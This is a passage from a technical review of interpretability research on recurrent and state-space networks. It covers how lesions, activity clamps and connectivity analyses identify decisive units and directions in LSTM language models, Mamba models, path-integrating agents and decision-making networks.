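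Unit 1150 also has the strongest connections to the gates of both number units. Lakretz and colleagues measured each weight's distance from the average of all incoming recurrent weights, in standard deviations:

| Weight from unit 1150 to | Forget gate | Input gate |
|---|---|---|
| Plural unit 776 | +8.1 | −16.2 |
| Singular unit 988 | +11.2 | −7.2 |

Among 650 weights drawn from a bell curve, the most extreme would typically lie about 3 standard deviations from the mean. While unit 1150 is positive, its connections to the number units push their forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, so the number units keep their contents. When unit 1150 turns negative after the verb, it pushes the gates the other way, so the number units can discard their contents and store the number of a new subject.

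The two number units also inhibit each other. Each has positive connections to the other's input and forget gates, but its activation is negative while it stores a number, so it pushes those gates shut. The other unit then neither keeps an old value nor writes a new one.

### Why the lesions need the wiring, and the reverse

Output weights alone don't identify the two number units, because ten other units in the second layer also have weights that separate singular from plural verbs. Removing any one of those ten doesn't have a comparable effect on the hard sentences. Lesions alone don't show what the two units do, since accuracy could fall because a unit stores the subject's number, because it boosts one verb form at the end, or because the network can't handle intervening nouns without it.

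Together, the two kinds of evidence rule out most of these alternatives. The signs of the output weights imply that removing unit 988 should impair singular verbs and removing unit 776 should impair plural ones, and the ablations had these effects. The gate connections explain why the damage appears over long distances, where the stored number must be protected from other nouns. Recordings during the sentences agree with both, since the input gates mostly close after the subject and the cell states stay steady until the verb.

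The evidence for unit 1150 is weaker. The scan included it, but removing it did not reduce accuracy to chance. Lakretz and colleagues also removed all the syntax units together and compared the result with removing each of 1,000 random sets of the same size. Removing the syntax units lowered accuracy significantly more in four of five tests with an intervening noun, and the difference fell just short of significance in the fifth (p = 0.052). They don't report how much of that effect is due to unit 1150, and the other syntax units had no clear connection to the number units.

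Units 776 and 988 resemble the state-holding units A and B in the four-unit network, and unit 1150 resembles the switch K. Single-unit lesions identified the memory units, but only the wiring identified a likely switch. Other units may share its function, as K2 does for K. A direct test would be to set unit 1150 to a negative value just before "cars" and check whether the number units then encode the wrong number. The unit is normally negative at the end of a clause, so the test would not require an unnatural value.

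### Short distances and nested sentences

Removing a number unit does not seriously impair agreement in short sentences such as "The boy greets", because many other units also carry the subject's number briefly. Lakretz and colleagues could read that number from the rest of the network for several words after the subject, until the next noun, when the activity switched to that noun's number. The ten units with separated output weights behave this way, and removing them lowered accuracy on the easy sentences more than removing random sets of ten did. When the intact network chose the wrong verb, the long-range units nearly always still encoded the right number, so the short-range units may have outweighed them.

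Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, repeated the lesions in 20 Italian networks of the same size, 19 of which they trained from different random starts. They ranked the units by the damage each did when removed alone, then removed the top one, the top two, and so on up to ten. When a singular noun came between a plural subject and its verb, average accuracy fell to chance after two removals, and every network reached chance after fewer than four.

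With more units removed, accuracy fell to about 10%, so the networks produced the singular verb almost every time. Singular is their default and plural requires a signal, so removing that signal causes systematic errors rather than random guessing.

Storing number in very few units is a common solution, since 19 of the 20 networks had units with the same gate behaviour. Having separate units for singular and plural is less common. In seven networks, the top unit stores both numbers, with opposite signs. Gender agreement depends on similarly few units. When the intervening noun had the other gender, removing three units left average accuracy at 56% for masculine subjects and 52% for feminine ones. The team didn't look for syntax units in Italian, so these networks provide no further evidence for the role of unit 1150.

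Such a small memory should fail when a sentence requires it to hold two grammatical numbers at once. In "The son that the girls near the father love avoids the farmer", the number unit has to hold the singular of "son" until "avoids". It cannot also store the plural of "girls", and the short-range units switch to the singular of "father" before the network reaches "love". The network should therefore get "avoids" right and "love" wrong, although "avoids" is further from its subject.

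As predicted, the Italian network did worse than chance on the inner verb but better than chance on the outer one when the two subjects differed in number. It made almost no errors when one long dependency ended before the next began. When the inner subject stood directly before its verb, the network made many errors but stayed above chance, which fits the idea that short-range units partly take over. These results are some of the best evidence for the mechanism, because the prediction came from the lesion and wiring analyses but was about sentences that neither had used. In the same study, 61 Italian-speaking students also found the inner verb harder, but they stayed above chance.

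### Decisive channels in state-space models

Most of the recent work concerns state-space models such as Mamba. They also carry a state from word to word, but each channel, the counterpart of a unit, updates its own part of the state separately:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

$A_t$ acts like a forget gate and $B_t$ like an input gate. $\Delta_t$ affects both, so a large value makes the channel forget faster and write more. The model computes $\Delta_t$ from the layer's current input, and no channel's state feeds directly into another's update. A counterpart of unit 1150 would therefore have to act from an earlier layer.

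*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to the number units' long memory in Falcon Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model. The model read lists of statements such as "Mike likes Sara" and then had to complete one of them. The team selected channels in which more than 70% of the state's components keep at least 70% of an early value until the end of the list. To keep 70% over 255 steps, a component must keep about 99.86% of its content at each step.

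In the three layers with the most of these channels, erasing their memory at the first statement sharply reduced recall of that statement. Doing the same to an equal number of random channels had little effect. This shows that the model relies on the selected channels as a group, although the comparison is somewhat lenient because most random channels would have lost the first statement anyway. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) likewise reports that, in several state-space models, removing the 5–10% of channels that contribute most to copying reduces recall more than removing random ones.

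A much smaller set was decisive in an experiment by Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*. They tested Falcon Mamba on MMLU, an exam in which the model has to answer with the letter of the right option, so it must know the answer and also retrieve its letter from the question. They cut off the later layers and removed all but a few of the 8,192 channels in each of the last two that remained:

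| Channels kept in the last two layers | MMLU | Tests of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Four in each | 52.3% | 37.2% |
| Four in the last layer only | 35.9% | 37.3% |
| Four in the layer before it only | 39.4% | 37.3% |
| None | 25.0% | 37.3% |

Without eight of its 16,384 channels, the model falls from a respectable score to guessing on tests that require retrieval, but its scores on tests that don't require retrieval are unaffected. According to Bick and colleagues, the channels in the earlier layer summarize each answer option, and those in the later layer select the correct one.

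But the pruning had already removed any backup. Bick and colleagues also studied Llamba-8B, which uses the newer Mamba-2 design, where groups of channels called heads share one $\Delta_t$. In its pruned version, three heads raised the MMLU score from 29.8% to 58.9%. In the intact model, removing 30 retrieval heads lowered the score only from 60.7% to 58.1%. Bick and colleagues attribute this small drop to redundancy among many weak heads. This is plausible, but they chose the 30 heads by a different test, looking up numbers in an invented dictionary, and none of the three heads from the pruned model is in the published top 50 of that ranking. The intact model's score may have dropped so little partly because the heads that matter most for MMLU were not removed.

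Replacing a component gave clearer evidence. A version of Llamba assembled from separately trained layers scored 33% on MMLU. Swapping in one attention head from the transformer it was trained to imitate raised the score to 44%, and swapping in a second head from the same layer raised it to 50%.

Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, asked whether a decisive set of units has to be the only one. In a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters, they selected the 5% of heads whose $\Delta_t$ responds specifically to the marker that opens a text. The intact model retrieved a fact from a text of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) in all 30 trials, but it failed in all 30 without these 254 heads. It still succeeded every time when they instead removed as many random heads, or heads with similarly strong gate activity. In an older Mamba-1 model, removing channels with similarly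 strong gate activity stopped retrieval as completely as removing the selected ones, so the selected channels were not the only decisive ones in that model.

Jiang and Zhang then selected 254 heads of the Mamba-2 model by a second rule. The two sets had only 13 heads in common, yet removing the second set damaged predictions just after the opening marker at least as much as removing the first. For predicting line breaks, removing the non-overlapping part of either set did more damage than removing random heads. Both sets are needed, as in an AND gate, so testing only one would have given a convincing result but missed part of the circuit.

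The signal used to select the heads also explained little of how they work. Changing the part of $\Delta_t$ that depends on the input raised the prediction error by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. (A rise of 1 nat means the probability of the correct word falls, on average, by a factor of about 2.7.) In the LSTM, by contrast, the gates explained what the number units did.

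Other results suggest that control spreads out as models grow. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that one recurrent block carries the information about what to retrieve in smaller hybrids of recurrent and attention layers, but several blocks share this role in larger ones. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) improved benchmark scores by 8.27% on average by amplifying "bottlenecks", but these are not small sets of units. In Mamba-130M, their method selected 668 of the 768 candidates.

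The components that matter most may also change with the text. Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, calculated how much each component of the state contributes to the output of several Mamba models. In the layers where these contributions varied most, choosing components separately for each stretch of text roughly halved the error compared with using a fixed set. A lesion scan on a single type of sentence could therefore find components that matter mainly for that type.

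## Units that shift where a path-integrating network stops

The number units in the language model of Lakretz and colleagues only have to hold a value until the verb arrives, whereas a network that tracks its own position has to update its stored value by the right amount at every step. Neuroscientists use the term path integration for estimating a position by adding up one's own movements, without landmarks. *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008) notes that foraging rodents do this well enough to return home in a roughly straight line.

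In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) trained networks to integrate their speed and stop at an unmarked reward. In a network of 512 neurons, they could shift where the network stopped by changing the output of fewer than 2% of the neurons. The neurons' activity poorly predicted which ones had this effect.

### An earlier network that tracks direction

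A heading is simpler to track than a path because it is a single angle. In *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system*, Cueva, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network of 100 units to output the current heading, given a starting direction and then only the speed of turning.

After training, the 88 active units fell into three classes. Compass units respond to heading but hardly to turning speed. The other two classes are shifter units, which respond to both. One fires more during clockwise turns and the other during counterclockwise turns.

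If we arrange the compass units in a ring by the heading each one prefers, the active units form a single bump at the current heading. Compass units with similar preferences excite one another and those with opposite preferences inhibit one another, which holds the bump together. A clockwise shifter excites compass units that lie clockwise of its own preferred heading and inhibits those that lie counterclockwise of it, so it pushes the bump clockwise.

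Cueva and colleagues tested this account by cutting all the outgoing connections of a class while the heading was supposed to stay constant:

| Connections cut | Effect on the bump |
|---|---|
| Compass units | disappears, leaving diffuse activity in many units |
| Clockwise shifters | drifts counterclockwise |
| Counterclockwise shifters | drifts clockwise |
| Both classes of shifters | stays in place |

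The two classes of shifters therefore push the bump in opposite directions even at rest, and it stays still because the pushes cancel. Cutting the clockwise shifters' connections impaired clockwise rotation and sped up counterclockwise rotation during turns. When the researchers restored the compass units' connections, a bump formed again without outside input.

They don't report lesions of equally large random groups, but the last row of the table largely serves as such a control. Cutting both classes of shifters removes more connections than cutting one but does less harm, so general damage can't explain the drift.

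The compass units store the state, as A and B do in the four-unit network, and the shifters change it, as K does. The tuning of each class of units, meaning what their activity responds to, correctly predicted the effect of lesioning that class. But because the lesions removed whole classes, they can't show whether a few shifters cause most of the change in state.

### Stopping at an unmarked place

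Hawes and Nolan's agents move along a track 200 units long, with a reward zone between 95 and 105. At each step the agent chooses to go or to stop, and if it goes, it moves a random distance. It receives its latest speed, a signal for the start and end sections of the track, and a signal when it has earned a reward. A cue marks the reward zone on half the trials, and on the rest the agent has to work out its own position by path integration.

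The zone leaves little room for error. An agent that undercounts every step by 6% would estimate its position as 100 when it had reached 106.

The agent could also learn to stop after a fixed number of steps. To rule this out, Hawes and Nolan halved or doubled the speeds after training. An agent that counted steps would have stopped about halfway to the zone or run far past it, but the trained agents still stopped in the right place.

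The team trained 162 networks by reinforcement learning, with different sizes, activation functions, numbers of extra layers and random starting weights. They kept only the networks that earned more than 95% of the possible reward, which was about half. Most of the detailed results come from one network of 512 ReLU neurons, followed by four further layers that turn its activity into a choice.

The network's dynamics also differ between moving and stopping. While the agent moves, the network's activity follows a stable fixed point that lies ahead of the current location. During a stop without reward, the stable fixed points form an approximate line, one for each location, so the network's estimate of the agent's location does not change.

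### Clamping directions instead of neurons

The hidden state is a list of 512 numbers, but many of them rise and fall together. Principal component analysis finds the direction in this 512-dimensional space along which activity varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each direction is a principal component, and a neuron's loading on a component is its weight in that direction.

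In the trained network, the first two components trace a loop as the agent moves along the track, and their values are enough to tell where the agent is. Most neurons contribute to several components.

Hawes and Nolan devised the low-dimensional activity clamp to test whether the network uses these directions. At every step, they convert the neurons' activities into component values, overwrite the chosen values, convert the result back into activities, and let the network continue from there.

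Suppose two neurons each have a mean activity of 2, and the first component is the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the second (−0.8, 0.6). If the current activities are (4, 6), they differ from the mean by (2, 4). The first component then has the value 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4, and the second −0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 0.8. Clamping the first component to zero leaves only 0.8 times the second direction, and adding the means back gives activities of (1.36, 2.48). Both neurons' activities change, although the experimenter has overwritten only one number. Clamping a component to zero holds it at its mean, just as a single unit can be silenced by holding it at its mean activity.

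With only the first four components free, the agent could still track its location, but it behaved less accurately. It needed 15 components to earn more than 99% of the reward, and more than 35 when the speeds differed from those in training. Clamping the components one at a time showed that the first, second and fourth were necessary. The third, which encodes speed, seemed to matter only at unfamiliar speeds.

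A component's share of the variance was a poor measure of its importance. The sixth component accounts for only 4.1% of the variance, but clamping it reduced reward on uncued trials by 93%, with little effect on how well the location could be read from the activity. The clamp doesn't seem to have done this by forcing the network into an unnatural state, since the activity stayed on its usual loop and each neuron stayed within its usual range. In contrast, increasing all recurrent weights by 10% drove the activity far off the loop and cut the reward to 12.8%.

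Hawes and Nolan also used clamping to impose a location, holding the first two components at the values they normally have at a chosen point on the track. The agent never stopped if that point was far from the reward zone, but stopped all along the track if it was in the zone or just before it. Even on trials with a cue, the agent responded to the cue only if the clamped values belonged to a place near the zone. Two directions out of 512 therefore control whether the agent stops, given the rest of the network.

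### Choosing neurons by their effect on the stop

The neurons with the largest loadings on these two components would be natural candidates for the most influential ones. Their activity typically ramps up or down towards the reward zone, so an experimenter with recordings would notice them first.

Hawes and Nolan instead ranked the neurons by a displacement score, which they measured as follows:

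1. They ran the network through a full trial with prepared inputs and a constant speed of 1, which removes the randomness of movement and choice.
2. They recorded the probability of stopping at each location and noted where it peaked.
3. They repeated the run with one neuron's output to the rest of the recurrent network set to zero, leaving its connections to the output layers intact.
4. The displacement score is the distance between the two peaks.

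If the peak moves from 100 to 112, the neuron has a score of 12. The score is meant to capture the neuron's influence on the network's running estimate, so keeping the output connections is a good choice. Otherwise, a neuron could get a high score through its direct effect on the "stop" output. Screening all 512 neurons takes only 512 extra runs, but it can miss redundant neurons. The score also measures only the peak's location, so a neuron whose loss makes the agent less likely to stop at any position could score zero.

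The team then manipulated the highest-scoring neurons together, in groups of four or eight (0.8% or 1.6% of the network). Silencing these neurons, or multiplying their output by factors such as 0.3 and 2.25, predictably shifted where the network stopped. Groups chosen by their loadings had to be larger to do this. The team also manipulated randomly chosen neurons, averaging over five draws, and concluded that a few neurons have most of the influence.

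These neurons were chosen because they moved the stop, so we would expect them to move it again in a second test. The scaling results are more informative because the screening only silenced neurons and never turned them up. Scaling an inactive neuron would have changed nothing, so these neurons must already be active before the stop, unlike the kick neurons of Torre and colleagues, which are inactive before a switch.

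The best controls are neurons with similar recorded activity. Hawes and Nolan took the 16 neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with location and silenced either the eight with the higher displacement scores or the eight with the lower ones. They did the same with the ten neurons with the largest loadings on the second component, silencing five at a time. Neurons with similar activity or loadings could differ markedly in their effect on behaviour, so these functional hubs, in the terms used earlier, were not reliably causal hubs.

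The group tests are harder to compare with the score because the team set the neurons' activity to zero, which also removes whatever the neurons send directly to the output layers. Some of the shift may therefore come from the final decision and not from the estimate of location. Repeating the group tests with the output connections intact would separate the two.

The influential neurons may carry velocity information. An earlier conference abstract, *Reverse engineering recurrent network models reveals mechanisms for location memory* (Hawes, 2024), reported that a small population carries this information through a network trained on a similar task, and that traditional neuroscience methods failed to find that population. If the same holds here, silencing such neurons would make the location estimate advance at the wrong rate, and the agent would stop too early or too late. These neurons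 would then resemble the shifters of the compass network. They would help determine when the network reaches the state that triggers the stop, but wouldn't trigger it themselves.

Tuning is a better guide to which units matter in some other path-integrating networks. In *Not so griddy*, Redman, Acosta and colleagues (2024) trained networks with 4,096 recurrent units to track a moving agent in a square arena. Some units developed activity like that of neurons in the rodent brain. Grid units are active at the points of a triangular lattice, border units along walls, and band units in parallel stripes. Removing the units that best fitted any of these three descriptions increased the error significantly more than removing random units did.

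Networks that tracked two agents at once were less sensitive to all three lesions, but more sensitive to the loss of units that carried information about one agent's position relative to the other. Testing only the three familiar classes would have missed the most important group. *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration* likewise questions the usual emphasis on grid cells. In that study, cutting the connections between groups of units showed that velocity information first reaches the band units, which then work with the grid units to update the position.

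### How the influential neurons connect

Hawes and Nolan next looked for the source of the two location directions in the recurrent weights. Singular value decomposition writes any weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_k s_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each part, or mode, measures how strongly the current activity matches the pattern $v_k$, multiplies the result by the singular value $s_k$, and outputs the pattern $u_k$ scaled by that product. The rank of a matrix is the number of modes with nonzero singular values.

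The bistable pair of Durstewitz and colleagues has weights of 0.36 and −0.36, and its weight matrix has rank 1. Its single mode multiplies the difference between the two units' activities by 0.36 and feeds the result back to them with opposite signs. If the activities are 0.9 and 0.1, the difference is 0.8, and the units receive +0.288 and −0.288.

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, showed that adding a few such modes to random weights can produce activity that varies along only a few directions, and that these directions can be predicted from the weights. Hawes and Nolan expected the same explanation to work for their network. All of its 512 singular values were above zero, but the first two averaged 5.2 times the mean of the rest. Clark, Marschall and colleagues (2024) report that the singular values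 of large biological wiring diagrams also fall off rapidly.

The output patterns of the first two modes closely matched the first two principal components. Activity in these modes followed the agent's location and contained almost no information about speed, while many later modes contained more.

When Hawes and Nolan sorted the neurons by displacement score, they also found that the leading modes contained strong connections between groups with similar effects on the stop. Within a mode, the weight from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ is the product of $s_k$, neuron $i$'s entry in $u_k$ and neuron $j$'s entry in $v_k$. The connection is therefore strong when both entries are large in magnitude, and their signs determine whether it excites or inhibits.

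This links the wiring to the lesion results, but it couldn't be used to find the influential neurons without lesions. A similar pattern appeared when the team sorted the neurons by their correlation with location or by their loadings on the second component, and neither measure had separated the influential neurons from the others.

### Why the strongest modes are not enough

If the leading modes carried out the whole computation, the network should work without the others. Hawes and Nolan rebuilt the recurrent weights from only the strongest modes and tested the agent again:

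| Modes kept | Speeds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | as in training | more than 75% of the reward, but too many stops after the zone |
| 224 or more | as in training | more than 99% of the reward |
| 128 | halved | no reward on uncued trials |
| more than 128 | doubled | first stop about as accurate as in the full network |

At double speed, networks with fewer modes made their first stop too early, although a network with only eight modes seemed to earn more reward than it did at normal speed. An agent that stops too early can still earn reward by stopping again inside the zone, so the position of the first stop shows the error more clearly than reward does.

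To find out what the weaker modes contribute, the team ran the agent at a constant speed and then changed the speed for one step. The activity in the first two modes moved to a slightly wrong value, but in the full network it returned to the correct value on the next step.

Suppose the estimate is 50 and the agent takes an unusually long step of 4. The estimate should become 54, but the leading modes move it only to 53. In the next step, the weaker modes add the missing 1 along with the new movement. Without this correction, six such errors in the same direction would add up to 6, enough to miss a zone that extends only 5 either side of its centre.

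When the team reduced the network to two modes just before the correcting step, the error remained. The estimate ended up too far ahead or too far behind, depending on the agent's location. Keeping four modes reduced the error, but only networks with more than 224 modes corrected it as well as the full network did.

Hawes and Nolan also rewrote the weights as connections between modes, so they could cut the influence of one mode on another. Removing the first or second mode's connection to itself reduced reward on uncued trials to zero, but removing this connection from any mode after the third had no effect. Cutting the weaker modes' inputs to either of the first two modes also soon brought reward to zero, while cutting the inputs to later modes left it above 99%. The corrective inputs were individually weak and spread over many modes, so a search for one strong connection would have missed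 them.

These lesions show that the leading modes need input from the weaker ones, but the lesions aren't a perfect test of error correction, because the leading modes may depend only on the average of that input. The case for error correction would be stronger if the agent also failed with each input held at its mean.

The mechanism also appeared in an agent that navigated a two-dimensional maze with five possible reward zones. With 64 modes, the agent collected all the rewards but took less efficient routes, and its location was harder to read from the first two components. After a one-step change in speed, the error in the first mode stayed below 0.2 units of activity in the full network but exceeded 1.0 in a network with two modes.

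The number of modes needed depends partly on how one chooses them. *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks* (Krause, Cook and colleagues, 2022) studied networks of 100 units that had to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other. One network needed its 88 strongest modes to match its original performance. In one case, adding the 61st mode made the network fail trials it had solved with 60.

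Krause and colleagues then selected directions differently. At many states that the network visits during the task, they looked for the direction whose removal from the weights would most change the next step. Fifteen such directions were enough. Hawes and Nolan's figure of 224 is therefore the number of modes the network needs when one ranks them by strength, and a smaller set of well-chosen directions might be enough.

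A smaller set of directions might still fail at new speeds. Krause and colleagues choose directions from the network's states during the trained task, but an unfamiliar speed can put the network in other states, where other directions may matter. Selecting the directions at the training speeds and then testing the agent at half and double speed would show how much of the weak connectivity the agent needs.

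## Networks in which no single unit is decisive

Hawes and Nolan could move their agent's stopping place by changing a few neurons, even though most neurons shared the directions that represented the agent's location. In some other trained networks, researchers have found important directions but no important units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for groups of units that serve one decision but not another, and found none in several networks. When they removed directions from the hidden state instead, they could nearly abolish one decision and leave the other almost intact.

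### Two decisions in one network

Ten of their networks, each with 256 units, learned a task that Valerio Mante and colleagues introduced in 2013. At every step, the network receives a noisy number for the direction of motion, another for colour, and a context signal indicating which of the two to judge. It has to report the sign of the relevant number. The networks were right on about 87% of trials in either context, compared with 50% for guessing.

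Individual units in these networks respond to mixtures of motion, colour and context. An example with two units shows how a variable can lie along a direction shared between units. Let motion $m$ and colour $c$ each be +1 or −1, and let the units' activities be $m + c$ and $m - c$. The network's motion output is the sign of the sum of the activities, and its colour output is the sign of their difference. If the sum or difference is zero, the corresponding output is chosen at random.

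| Intervention | Activities left | Motion correct | Colour correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $m+c$, $m-c$ | 100% | 100% |
| Silence unit 1 | 0, $m-c$ | 75% | 75% |
| Silence unit 2 | $m+c$, 0 | 75% | 75% |
| Remove the sum | $c$, $-c$ | 50% | 100% |
| Remove the difference | $m$, $m$ | 100% | 50% |

Silencing either unit harms both decisions equally, so neither is a motion unit or a colour unit. Removing a direction, however, harms only one decision. If a hundred units shared the motion signal equally, silencing one would remove only 1% of it, which would rarely change the sign of the sum.

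### Removing a subspace

To find such directions in the trained networks, Saha and colleagues multiply the hidden state $h$ by a matrix $Q$ and divide the result into three blocks:

$$Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{res}\,]$$

They train $Q$ so that a simple readout can make the motion decision from $z_A$ alone and the colour decision from $z_B$ alone. Everything else goes into the residual, $z_{res}$. To remove a block, they hold it at zero throughout the run, much as Hawes and Nolan clamped components, and use $Q^{-1}$ to convert the result back into unit activities.

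They tried three kinds of matrix. A permutation only reorders the units, so each block is a group of units. A rotation allows blocks of shared directions, but the directions must be at right angles, like the sum and difference above. A general invertible matrix also allows directions at other angles, which are necessary if, for example, the two units' activities are $m + c$ and $c$. Motion then changes only unit 1 and colour changes both units equally, so the two directions are 45 degrees apart and no rotation can separate them.

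A good split produces a double dissociation, in which removing each block harms its own decision and spares the other. Saha and colleagues score this by taking the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy and subtracting the larger of the two unintended ones, with negative results counted as zero. Permutations and rotations scored close to zero for every block size from 2 to 50. Slanted directions worked:

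| Removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

These averages give a score of 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. The score rises with block size until the blocks have 15 to 20 dimensions, then levels off.

To check whether a matrix this flexible could split any network, the team tested 100 random matrices per network that stretched the hidden state by the same amounts as the trained matrix, and also retrained $Q$ with shuffled targets. The random matrices scored 0.0009 on average and the retrained ones 0.010, compared with 0.261 for the real split, so the directions reflect something about the network.

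The near-zero score for groups of units is evidence against units that specialise in motion or colour, but it doesn't exclude a causal hub that serves both decisions. Removing such a hub would harm both, and the score would again be zero. Silencing the 256 units one at a time would settle the question, but Saha and colleagues don't report doing this.

### An axis that predicts motion but doesn't control it

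Mante and colleagues used regression to find a single axis for each variable, the weighted sum of activities that best predicts it. In the networks of Saha and colleagues, these axes accounted for 77% of the variance in motion, 76% in colour and over 99.9% in context. Yet removing any one of them at every step changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

Saha and colleagues conclude that the computation depends on many more dimensions than one, which fits the rise in the score up to 15 or 20. But regression also finds the direction that best reads out a variable, which can differ from the direction in which the variable moves the activity. Suppose unit 1 has activity $m + n$ and unit 2 has activity $n$, where $m$ is the motion signal and $n$ is shared noise. The best axis for reading motion is the difference between the units, because the noise cancels. If we remove that difference, both units are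 left with $m/2 + n$. Half of the motion signal remains, and if the noise is small, the activity still has the same sign as $m$.

The context signal arrives again at every step, so removing its trace from the hidden state doesn't stop it from influencing the next update. The regression also used only the last step of the stimulus, and the relevant direction may be different earlier. The test therefore shows that the network doesn't rely on these particular axes, but not how many dimensions the network does rely on.

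### The activation function matters

Saha and colleagues also trained networks of 256 units on 11 tasks at once, using two versions of the function $f$ in the update rule. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU and never gives a negative output, whereas tanh gives outputs between −1 and 1. Both kinds of network exceeded 95% accuracy on every task. The team then tried to separate two unrelated tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger:

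| Blocks made of | Score with softplus | Score with tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units, sorted by task preference | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions at right angles | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Slanted directions | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus network, 74% of the units varied at least three times as much in one task as in the other, compared with 30% in the tanh network. A search for a better grouping of the tanh units raised their score only to 0.08. Two networks of the same size can therefore learn the same tasks equally well even though only one has specialised groups of units.

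This may help explain why some searches for decisive units succeed. Torre and colleagues use networks with ReLU, as do Hawes and Nolan, and ReLU closely resembles softplus. But the activation function can't be the whole explanation, because the language model of Lakretz and colleagues passes its units' outputs through tanh and still has two decisive number units.

When two tasks shared most of their computation, no kind of block separated them. The best score was 0.052 for the pair of tasks that compare stimuli with and without a delay, and 0.048 for the pair that compare them with and without a context cue.

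### Fifty units that keep time

*State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors*, first posted in July 2025, reports silencing every unit separately. The network receives three stimuli, each lasting 10 to 50 steps, with delays between them, and has to pick the longest. Ten trained networks averaged 88.1% correct, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

Each of the 50 units holds a complex number, which we can picture as the hand of a clock. During a delay, the hand turns by a fixed angle at every step, and the unit's visible activity is the hand's horizontal position. A hand that starts at the far right and turns 6 degrees per step reaches the far left after 30 steps, so the unit's activity ramps down steadily. If the same hand starts at the top, the unit's activity peaks at step 15, when the hand points right, and the unit looks like a "time cell" that marks the middle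 of the delay. In the trained network, 61.8% of the units were ramping cells and 21.0% were time cells.

The researchers tested the network on 25,000 trials after each lesion. At 88% accuracy, this gives a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so even a modest effect would have been visible. No single lesion significantly reduced accuracy, and the two units whose loss reduced it most were not part of the time-cell sequence. Cumulative removal of fast-turning units reduced accuracy far less than cumulative removal of slow ones.

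The design of the network makes a switch unit impossible. Each unit updates only its own clock hand, and the units' signals are combined only at the output. Losing a unit therefore removes one term from a weighted sum and can't affect the other units. The researchers also trained with dropout, which randomly sets a tenth of the values it acts on to zero and so discourages a network from relying on any one of them. The experiment is a clear example of many units sharing a task, but it doesn't show how often this happens in networks whose units can influence one another.

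### The memory of a maze

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, studied agents that repeatedly run the same maze. The maze is a 10-by-10 grid, and the agent sees only the nine cells around it. When it reaches the goal, it returns to the start but keeps its hidden state. It typically needs about 250 steps to explore and settle on a good route. After that, its hidden state follows a closed loop, once per run.

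The loops differ with the route, and Li and colleagues related the two using canonical correlation analysis, which finds a weighted sum of the units' activities and a weighted sum of the route's features that correlate as strongly as possible, then looks for further pairs. At least ten pairs had correlations above 0.7.

To find out whether the agent uses these directions, the team copied the hidden state of a settled agent into one at the start of a run, with some of the directions replaced by random values:

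| Hidden state at the start | Typical steps until the route is settled |
|---|---|
| Blank | 250 |
| Exact copy | 50 |
| Copy with only the best-correlated directions kept | 50 |
| Copy with only the best-correlated directions randomised | 250 |

The best-correlated directions are thus both necessary and sufficient for the remembered route. The third row is a strong control because randomising all the other directions did no harm. The paper doesn't give the number of directions kept, so it is hard to tell how compact the memory is. The team also didn't lesion single units, so an influential unit could still exist.

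Correlation predicted the causal effect here, but not for the regression axes of Saha and colleagues. One likely reason is that the maze agent can't recover its memory from the input without exploring again, whereas Saha and colleagues' network receives evidence at every step. Li and colleagues also randomised a whole set of directions, so the same information was less likely to survive elsewhere.

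They also added random noise to the hidden state during a run. In most environments, the activity soon returned to its loop, but it could take much longer in two arcade games with moving enemies or prey. Silencing one unit briefly is a similar disturbance, so a stable network may recover from it before the behaviour changes.

### Compensation and relearning

*Recurrent neural circuits overcome partial inactivation by compensation and re-learning* (2024) found that networks trained to make perceptual decisions can recover after some of their units are silenced. Intact pathways can compensate for the silenced units if the network is complex enough, and a network that keeps learning can use feedback during the inactivation to relearn the task with its remaining units. The harm that inactivating a circuit does to a behaviour is therefore not always a reliable measure of how much the circuit contributes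 to it, though neuroscientists often assume that it is.

A large lesion can have a small effect on accuracy. Suppose two groups of units each receive the same evidence with independent noise, and either group alone would choose correctly 84% of the time. If the noise follows a bell curve, adding their signals raises accuracy to 92%. Silencing one group therefore removes half of the circuit but lowers accuracy by only 8 percentage points. The loss may shrink if the remaining group then learns to use its evidence better.

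The 2021 preprint of *Recurrent neural circuits overcome partial inactivation by compensation and re-learning* reports that inactivation had weaker effects in networks with a more distributed architecture. The effects could be predicted from changes in the phase plane, a map of where the activity moves from each possible state. The study also proposes a Functional Integrity Index, which measures how much an inactivation alters the network's computation and predicts how much it will impair behaviour.

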